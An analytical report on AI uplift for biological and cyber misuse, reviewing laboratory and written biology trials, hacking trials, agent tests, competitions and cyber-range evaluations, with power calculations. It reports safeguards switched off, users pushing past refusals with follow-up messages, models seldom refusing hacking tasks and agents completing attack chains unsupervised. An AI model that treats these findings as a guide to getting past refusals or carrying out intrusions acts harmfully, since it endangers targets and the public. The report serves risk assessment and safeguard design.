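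Unapproved agents matter for misuse because the employer has no record of what they do. The provider may still have a record, but it sees the user only as a private customer.

### From firms to people who can run an agent

An intruder would want an agent that can use a command line, reach the internet and work with few restrictions. The calculation below starts with a million American workers and estimates how many have such an agent through their employer. The first two shares come from surveys, but the last three are invented because none of the surveys above measures them.

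| Step | Share | Source of the share | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for a firm that reports using AI | 32% | Bonney and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | 320,000 |
| Personally uses AI at work | 30% | DSIT, UK firms, early 2025 | 96,000 |
| Uses an agent as well as a chatbot | 20% | Assumed | 19,200 |
| Has an agent with a command line and internet access | 25% | Assumed | 4,800 |
| Faces few restrictions on what the agent does | 25% | Assumed | 1,200 |

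Even before the assumptions are applied, the chain conflicts with the worker survey of May 2026. It implies that 96,000 of the million workers use AI, while the survey implies 452,000. The British figure accounts for part of the gap. It is more than a year older than the survey, comes from whoever was responsible for technology at each firm, and counts every firm equally regardless of size. Using the average for large firms, 20% of staff, would make the result smaller still. The British figure also misses workers who use AI without telling their employer.

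Starting from 452,000 and keeping the three assumptions gives 5,650 people instead of 1,200. Changing the assumptions matters even more, with the result ranging from 452 people if each is 10% to 56,500 if each is 50%. Multiplying averages could also understate the true number, because the people who have agents are probably also the most likely to have a command line.

There is some evidence on the missing steps. Bonney and colleagues found that 41% of American firms using AI use it in IT, one of the more common areas, but this is again a share of firms rather than of people. Surveys also ask about restrictions, but mostly not the ones that would limit a user who means harm. In Britain, 84% of firms using AI said that people checked or contributed to its output at least to some degree, but this would not stop a malicious user who does the checking. The relevant restrictions are which systems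 the agent can reach, what the model refuses to do and whether anyone reads the logs.

Not everyone with a suitable agent is new to the pool of people able to do serious harm. Many will be programmers and system administrators, because firms buy agents with a command line for those jobs, and some of them could have broken into a network without AI. The number added to the pool is therefore smaller than the number with a suitable agent, and estimating it would require measuring skill and access in the same people.

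### What an employer adds

Most people gain very little access to AI through an employer that they could not get on their own. OpenAI offers its office agent on a free plan. According to the ONS, free-to-use software was also the most common way for British firms in manufacturing, retail and several other industries to adopt AI, so their staff use tools that are available to anyone.

Employers matter more when they pay for heavy use. The median firm in Ramp's top 1% spends $7,401 per employee each month, which few private customers could match. Some firms also have zero data retention or trusted access, and an agent inside a company's network already has a foothold that an outsider would have to gain. These advantages mostly make existing users more dangerous if they turn to harm, and do less to increase the number of users. Someone who steals this access gets the same advantages but would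 not be counted in a survey of employees.

The use of AI at work has spread well beyond computing jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use it. This would enlarge the pool of people able to do serious harm only if those workers learned something at work that helped them with a task like network intrusion.

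Business users mostly use AI for office writing. In firms where workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it to write or edit, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyse documents. Someone who has edited a few hundred emails with a chatbot has had little practice in breaking down a technical problem or noticing that an agent has gone wrong. Programmers who supervise agents every day get plenty of that practice, but they started with more skill.

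None of these surveys tests whether experience with agents carries over to unfamiliar technical work. A trial could test this by giving the same agent and the same new task to two groups with similar education, one with a year of using agents at work and one with none. If the experienced group did no better, the argument that office practice enlarges the pool would be much weaker. If it did much better, the hours people spend directing agents would be a more useful statistic than the share of firms that pay for AI.

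## Trials of AI help in biology

The biology trials published so far have tested whether people do better with AI than with the internet alone. Novices with AI did far better on difficult written problems, but in the one large laboratory trial, they finished the work no more often than novices without it. No trial has yet tested whether a year of directing agents at work helps people with an unfamiliar technical task.

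### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody's work could produce anything dangerous.

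Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI.

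Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory with almost no guidance. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without. Active Site also gives the success rates for each task:

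| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. Cell culture came closest, with a gap at least that large in AI's favour expected about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and statistically significant. But the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding dropouts can bias a comparison.

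The AI group also got further with the tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. These results overlap as evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

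Because so few people finished, the team also pooled all five tasks in a single model after the trial. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Its estimate for the full core sequence was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. That is much lower than the nearly threefold gain in making a virus that would come from multiplying 1.42 by itself for three tasks.

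The table also shows why multiplying average success rates underestimates the capable pool. The internet group's rates for the three core tasks multiply to about 1.2%, yet 6.6% of the group completed all three. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. But even the rates for DNA assembly and virus production alone multiply to only 2.2%. The same few people tended to succeed at both. With only five finishers, the comparison is rough, but treating the steps as independent would have predicted at most a third as many.

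### How large an effect the trial could have found

Hong and colleagues expected far more people to complete the core tasks than actually did. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% would complete them with the internet and 40.4% with AI, and 75 people per group would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed them, so the trial had a much lower chance of detecting a plausible improvement from AI.

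A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p and q are the success rates without and with AI, and a and b are values from the bell curve that depend on how strict the test is and how much power the researchers want. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the part in square brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436, a ratio of about 40.5. For 80% power and the conventional 5% test for a difference in either direction, (a + b)² is 7.85, so the trial would need about 320 people per group. Active Site tested only for an improvement, which lowers (a + b)² to 6.18 and the requirement to about 250 per group, still more than three times the number it had.

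The same formula gives the numbers for other effects:

| True success rate with AI | Increase over 6.6% | People needed per group, test for improvement only | People needed per group, test in both directions | Power with 77 per group, test for improvement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 1.42-fold | 1,200 | 1,500 | 16% |
| 13.2% | 2-fold | 250 | 320 | 40% |
| 19.8% | 3-fold | 80 | 100 | 79% |
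| 26.4% | 4-fold | 40 | 50 | 96% |

Hong and colleagues did a similar calculation after the trial and found that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. Forecasters and experts surveyed before the results came out gave a median prediction that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

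Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, also modelled the size of the pool. That model's coaching scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in the laboratory. The trial's 95% range for the difference between the groups, from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, excludes an increase that large. The AI models of mid-2025 did not give novices that much help within eight weeks, even on a simplified task.

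Smaller effects remain possible and would matter in a large population. If the pooled estimate of 1.32 applied to everyone in Righetti's current pool of 89,000, the pool would grow by about 28,000 people. At the ends of the 95% range, it would shrink by about 28,000 or grow by 120,000. A trial in which nine people finished can't narrow this range much.

The trial also lasted only 156 working hours, or about four full-time weeks, while most successes would take a year or more according to the survey Righetti used. The trial could not show whether participants who had got further by the end of the eighth week would have finished with more time.

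In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy equipment, obtain controlled materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The success rates of 5% and 7% are therefore not estimates of how many undergraduates could make a dangerous virus.

### Problems on a computer

Results looked very different for tasks done on a computer. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, studied novices using models of about the same age. The novices were given eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions to design and programming tasks lasting up to 13 hours (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

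Novices with only the internet got about 5% of these very hard problems right, while novices with AI got a little over 17% right, or roughly three and a half times as many. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

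Experts working without AI had attempted four of the problem sets, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with AI beat them on three. The novices scored 28% to the experts' 22% on a test of practical virology, and 41% to 31% on one about human pathogens. The experts stayed ahead on molecular biology, with 33% to the novices' 25%. The comparison shows that AI can make up for missing training on a written test, but experts with the same AI might well have stayed ahead of the novices.

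The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, about twice the score of novices with AI help. Many participants would have done better by copying the best available model's answer. They often deferred to the models, but 83% tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

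AI gave no advantage on one long virology design problem, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Everyone had received the key research paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the problem therefore tested reading rather than searching the literature. If they are right, AI helped on the other problems partly by finding the right source, and someone who already knows what to read would gain less from it. The evidence is weak, though, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

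The study also had few participants. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, using AI for some tasks and the internet for others. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each. The non-scientists' many answers give a good idea of how AI helped those ten people, but a less certain idea of how it would help the public.

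Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The figure comes from AI analysis of what participants wrote, so it includes people who never mentioned whether they had difficulty. It is good evidence that refusals rarely hindered participants on these test questions, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if someone asked for help with an attack.

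### Between a good answer and a finished experiment

Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so the age of the models can't explain the difference between the studies. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies. They recommend separately measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

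In a written test, an expert has already turned the problem into a precise question, whereas a novice who sees an experiment fail in the laboratory has to work out what to ask and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that many participants lacked the background to notice wrong or incomplete advice. In the DNA assembly task, for example, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

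Physical skills are also hard to explain in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less than they had expected, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although those who uploaded more pictures showed no sign of doing better at cell culture.

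But the difficulty begins before lab work, at the planning stage. In the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, which found no material uplift in biology, specialists estimated that an AI-assisted biological plan had, on average, a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. An earlier trial by RAND, using models from summer 2023, also found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI.

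AI sometimes helps with long tasks too. The largest gain in the Scale AI and SecureBio study came on a programming task about designing pieces of DNA, where average scores rose from 17% to 78%. That task is done entirely on a computer, so a model can do most of it. AI may help novices most where it can take over the work, and less where they have to judge its advice and carry it out themselves. If so, trials of people with chatbots will be a poor guide to the effect of agents, which can do more of the work.

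Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task using harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A final chemical test confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without.

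Ten people are far too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this wide in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't measure what people could do alone.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed not to make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials like theirs should focus on how AI changes people's work instead of testing for statistical significance. That is sensible for designing safeguards, but estimating the size of the capable pool requires a reliable success rate, which takes many participants.

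In Active Site's data, people in the AI group who reported more previous experience with AI did no better at cell culture. Each standard deviation of additional experience multiplied the odds of success by 0.78, with a range of 0.46 to 1.31. People who used the models more during the trial did not clearly do better either. This is early and weak evidence against the idea that practice with AI at work carries over to lab work and so enlarges the pool of people able to do serious biological harm. The data cover only one task and only chatbots, and everyone had taken the same short course.

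### Experts and agents

The people closest to being able to make a dangerous pathogen mostly have some biological training, but nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of AI help for such people. In a post published by METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, one of the Active Site trial's organisers explains why such trials are hard to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define for original research than for an established method, and work with dangerous applications needs closer oversight.

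For now, AI developers mostly test experts on written work. Anthropic ran two such trials of its Claude Mythos Preview model, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with PhDs produced better plans with the model than with the internet alone, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable. Like the planning trials with novices, these trials do not show whether anyone could carry out the work.

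Developers' overall judgements about their models have also become less reassuring. Anthropic judged that its Sonnet 5 model could give only limited help to people otherwise unable to develop biological or chemical weapons, but it was less sure how much the model might speed up the work of people with existing expertise. The company was much more concerned about the more capable Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

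Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that block some biology tasks, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes similar ones. The judgement about Fable 5 concerns what the model could do for a malicious actor if it had no safeguards, so it does not describe what an ordinary business customer can get from the model. It also isn't a success rate, so it gives no basis for estimating how many of Active Site's 77 participants would have finished with Fable 5.

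There is even less evidence on agents. Active Site's participants mostly used chatbots, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the effect of tools built on the models. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a laboratory test of agents. It tested them on three kinds of computer-based work, including designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did best on tasks where they could draw on published methods and worst on tasks that required new reasoning.

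Liu and colleagues then ran three small laboratory experiments. A robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. More than four in five of Active Site's participants had failed when they tried a DNA assembly task by hand. The tasks differed, and the experiments did not test whether a novice could have set up the robot. Still, the results suggest that automation could spare anyone with access to a suitable laboratory some of the manual work at which novices fail.

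A randomised trial of novices working with an agent and a robot would test this directly, but none appears to have been published by late 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial comparing the company's model with a rival, and reports that laboratory trials of more capable models are in their early stages.

### How forecasters reacted

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked what share of each group would complete the three core tasks:

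| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the least accurate, overestimating the internet group's success more than fourfold, though the size of the error is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. Their error casts some doubt on Righetti's model, which relies on such opinions. If experts commonly forget how hard their work is for beginners, the model's estimates of laboratory success will tend to be too high, both with AI and without it.

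The respondents also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Such a small change makes sense if most of the risk doesn't depend on novices. Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in success roughly doubled the estimated risk. These numbers would fit if a third of the original risk, or 0.1 percentage points, rose in proportion to novices' laboratory success while the rest stayed the same. The median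 estimate for a 50% success rate, 1.3%, implies almost the same share. Medians need not follow one formula, but the answers are consistent with a belief that novices contribute a good deal to the risk and that accidents and trained people contribute more.

After seeing the result, respondents also made more cautious forecasts for future trials. They expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it repeated it in 2030. They made these predictions before Anthropic released Fable 5. Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, so the expected rise of one percentage point a year could be much too slow.

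Respondents' opinions about the risk of an outbreak also fell within a narrower range in the second survey. By then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group. This makes the agreement weaker evidence that they were right than if they had reached it independently.

### Keeping trials up to date

Active Site published its main results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Participants used Claude Opus 4, and by September 2026 Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.1. A finding of no large effect becomes less reassuring with each new model, and a larger trial takes longer to prepare and run.

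The models changed during the trial. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. The result therefore reflects access to the leading companies' models that summer, not the effect of any single model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version of a model for the length of a trial. This would make the result easier to interpret, but the model would be older by the time the result was available.

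Comparison groups without AI are also becoming harder to maintain as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and office software, and they will become less like the public. Active Site blocked AI websites and AI summaries in search results, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The same guidelines recommend a stricter threshold for statistical significance, 0.5% instead of 5%, for new claims about cause and effect. At that threshold, a trial designed to detect a doubling from 6.6% would need about 540 people per group. An easier task that about half of participants complete would require fewer people, but success at it is a poorer guide to whether someone could make a virus.

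METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to that of developing a leading biology benchmark. The bigger obstacle was finding skilled staff, since the trial took four people more than a year. METR recommends running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. One trial could test several models, because recruitment and preparation account for most of the expense, but measuring each model's effect separately would require enough participants for each model.

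METR also warns that trials may underestimate what AI lets people do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Businesses pay for many of those tools, so their adoption of AI could affect biological risk even if employers give hardly anyone new access.

Under the proposal for twice-yearly trials, companies will release some models before anyone has tested them in a laboratory. METR considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result. It recommends building those safeguards in advance, since they take months to develop. A company can add them later to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

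## Trials and agent tests in hacking

In hacking, researchers can give an agent the same task they gave to people and check both results on a computer, without a laboratory. In 2026, RAND published a trial of people using chatbots that found little clear benefit from AI, and four weeks later it reported that an agent had solved all the same challenges.

### The same challenges, with chatbots and with an agent

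The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the chatbot trial. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people and set them cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A random half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the rest worked without AI. Three of the challenges were attack chains, which link several steps into one complete operation.

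On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to settle much about either group. If 10% of novices could finish the easiest chain without AI and 28% could with it, researchers would need about 70 novices per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, by the formula applied earlier to the Active Site trial. Each half of RAND's trial had fewer than 80 people, including both novices and technical participants. Detecting a 5-point gain among technical participants, say from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,400 people per group. The gains of 18 and 5 points are therefore weak evidence that novices gained more.

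Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on, but helped them less at later steps. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a case study of a novice who took up hacking exercises with an agent. The agent made it easier to start by providing an overview and some structure, but it also created problems of trust and dependency. This kind of help could still enlarge the capable pool if it keeps people from giving up, and Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

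Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither result was statistically significant. Both compare only people who finished, and those who finished with AI may have differed from those who finished without it.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved all of them. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

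| | Chatbot trial | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the hacking | 157 people, half of them with AI | Claude Code, started by researchers |
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours for the harder challenges | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | All solved |
| Cost of using the models | Not compared | Under $20 for the whole set |
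| Comparison group | People without AI | None |

RAND changed both the models and the way of using them between the two studies, so nobody can tell from the results how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by running the 2025 models inside the same agent software and giving people the 2026 models as plain chatbots. If the software made most of the difference, businesses that build better tools around existing models would enlarge the pool of capable people.

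### What a novice still has to do

The chatbot trial tested how much AI advice helps a novice. Once an agent can complete the job by itself, the user's hacking skill hardly matters, a sudden jump that simple models of the pool leave out. The novice only has to install the agent, get it to accept the job, and notice if it stalls.

For illustration, suppose 60% of novices can install the agent, 70% of those can get it to cooperate, and it completes 90% of the jobs it accepts. Then 38% of novices would succeed. Teaching them to hack would barely change that figure, but giving them a preinstalled agent would raise it to 63%.

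Employers install agents for their staff, so business adoption could matter more in hacking than in biology. Sperisen and colleagues think some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install and run. They also expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can talk users through the steps. An employer's help would then matter less each year.

All three percentages in the example are guesses, because Sperisen and colleagues did not randomly assign novices to use agents. The people who started Claude Code were researchers who already knew the challenges. Even if their prompts have no technical content, such people can still recognize a finished job or a stuck agent better than a beginner can.

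The targets were also easy in that nobody was watching them or trying to throw the intruder out. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Sperisen and colleagues infer that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That inference seems fair, since the agent needed so little from its user, but it doesn't extend to a company with a competent security team.

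In one case, a model used another model's earlier progress on the same target. This saved time and money, so the run overstates what the model could have done from a clean start. The same could happen outside a test, on a network whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

A trial of novices using agents would be much easier to run in hacking than in biology. If 20% of novices succeeded with a chatbot and 60% with an agent, about 20 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's biology trial would have needed hundreds of people. RAND could have compared agents with chatbots using a fraction of the people it had already recruited.

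### Refusals and AI-written code

Half of the people with AI in RAND's chatbot trial had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues found that refusals made participants less efficient, so some of the disappointing uplift may have come from the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the models. But people who ask more questions, or more pointed ones, will meet more refusals, so comparing participants who had requests refused with those who did not would be a poor way to measure how much the safeguards helped.

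Refusals were much rarer in a mid-2025 test of ten models by Che, Poveda and colleagues. *Script Kiddie Uplift* takes its name from slang for a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's programs. It used eight tasks that such a person might try, and experts checked that each step was feasible. The models seldom refused to help, even though they recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Much of hacking is programming that also has legitimate uses, which may explain why models often don't treat the requests as objectionable.

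Che and colleagues also had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Novices got 0.88 steps further on average with the code, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 1.71, and they completed more steps with it in seven of the eight tasks. If AI made no difference and each task were equally likely to favour either condition, novices would do better with the code in at least seven of the eight tasks about 4% of the time.

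A second analysis, which compared effect sizes task by task, was less clear. It estimated a 59% chance (95% range 46% to 72%) that a person with the code would outdo a person without it, where 50% means no difference. Together, the results suggest a real but modest benefit. Being able to complete one more step makes someone capable of serious harm only if they could already complete all the others.

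### Hacking competitions

Competitions involve far more people than trials, but the players choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not in a three-day contest of 36 challenges. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as much as those without, while teams overall completed up to 1.4 times as much. Weaker teams with agents were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without them and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

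Measured by the share of challenges solved, the other teams in the same contest gained more from agents than the best teams did. Across all active participants, the solve rate of teams with agents was 3.2 times that of teams without. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.7, with 27% of challenges solved against 16%. The best teams became much faster with agents, but they had less room to increase the number of challenges they could solve.

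If Hack The Box assigned skill levels based on how well teams did in the same contest, its comparison understates how much agents help beginners. A team that had an agent and still finished near the bottom was probably weak to begin with or used the agent badly, while a team that finished beside it without AI may have been more skilled. Grouping teams by their results in earlier contests would avoid this problem.

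Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab has a longer record, from a yearly contest aimed largely at students. In Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, the break comes in 2026, when 14,286 people took part:

| | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard challenges that teams solved | 5–7% | Above 18% |
| Median time until the first team solved a hard challenge | About 40 minutes (2024 and 2025) | 5 minutes |
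| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 81% (2025) | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 (2025) | 0 |
| US school teams that solved at least one hard challenge | About one in five (2025) | Half |

The five-minute figure covers only the quickest team on each challenge, so a few teams with good agents could have produced it. The solve rates and the results of newcomers, who had not learned from earlier contests, are better evidence about the field as a whole. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, more than double the share in 2025.

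Kearns and colleagues did not observe which tools people used, though they think AI is the most plausible cause of the change. Easier challenges could account for some of it. But the 2026 logs contain automated probing and wrong answers that arrived faster than any person could have entered them. Some players seem to have started agents they could not fully supervise.

Results for players who returned for a second contest are harder to interpret. Among 800 whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41% of the 3,824 who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suspect that AI may be hindering learning. But percentile ranks only compare players with one another, so a returning player who has learned a lot can still fall in rank if many newcomers use AI agents.

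Whether a player understood the solution matters much less for the size of the pool of capable people than it does for education. A schoolchild who can use an agent to break into a system belongs in the pool for that task, and a lack of understanding limits them only when the agent gets stuck.

### Does AI level skill or reward it?

Business adoption of AI could turn many ordinary users into capable hackers if AI mainly helps people with weak hacking skills. If it mainly helps strong hackers, the pool stays about the same size and its members get more done. Hack The Box expects AI to mainly help strong hackers. Its chief executive, Haris Pylarinos, told IT Brief that AI "does not eliminate the need for human expertise", but the company sells cybersecurity exercises and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

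Most of the evidence from novices suggests that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers. Che and colleagues found that participants below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had AI-written code. Part of this gain may be chance, since people who do badly on one set of tasks tend to do somewhat better on the next, with or without help. RAND's chatbot trial offers weak evidence of the same narrowing, and CyLab's top fifty teams finished 2026 with identical scores.

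In real attacks, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on defence against hackers, AI agents have increased attackers' speed and scale, but the tools the agents use give the typical attacker "no new capability" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). However, a person who could never have used those tools without an agent would have gained a great deal.

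The two sides may be describing different stages of the same process. Imagine an attack of ten steps, in which the agent gets through each step alone with probability a, and if it gets stuck, its user rescues it with probability r. The chance of completing the attack is (a + (1 − a) × r)^10. Let r be 10% for a novice and 80% for an expert:

| Agent's chance of getting through a step alone | Novice completes the attack | Expert completes the attack |
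|---|---|---|
| 0% (no agent) | About 0% | 11% |
| 70% | 4% | 54% |
| 90% | 39% | 82% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% |

A mediocre agent raises the expert's chances by 43 percentage points and the novice's by only 4. Replacing it with a very reliable one adds another 44 points for the expert and 87 for the novice. So agents widen the gap between experts and novices while they still often need human help, and narrow it once they rarely do. The results for Hack The Box's elite teams resemble the 70% row, and those from RAND's agent test resemble the bottom row.

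Which row applies depends on the target as well as the agent, so the same agent could make everyone equally capable against a neglected server but still leave experts with an advantage against a bank. The numbers are invented, and a real user's ability to rescue an agent would vary from step to step. But given this pattern, a finding that novices gain little from this year's agents is poor evidence of how much they will gain from next year's.

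### Networks with defences

A cyber range is a simulated network that researchers build for practice attacks. It is a harder test than a single capture-the-flag exercise because the agent has to link many steps across several machines. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Agents lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. Within a few months, that judgement no longer held on AISI's ranges.

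AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts in April 2026, the first model to do so. Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, averaged 16 steps. A model can therefore solve every exercise in a set and still fall well short of taking over even a weakly defended network.

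A three-in-ten success rate is more worrying than it sounds, because five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success if they are independent and nobody interferes. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was succeeding in six of ten attempts in AISI's tests. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

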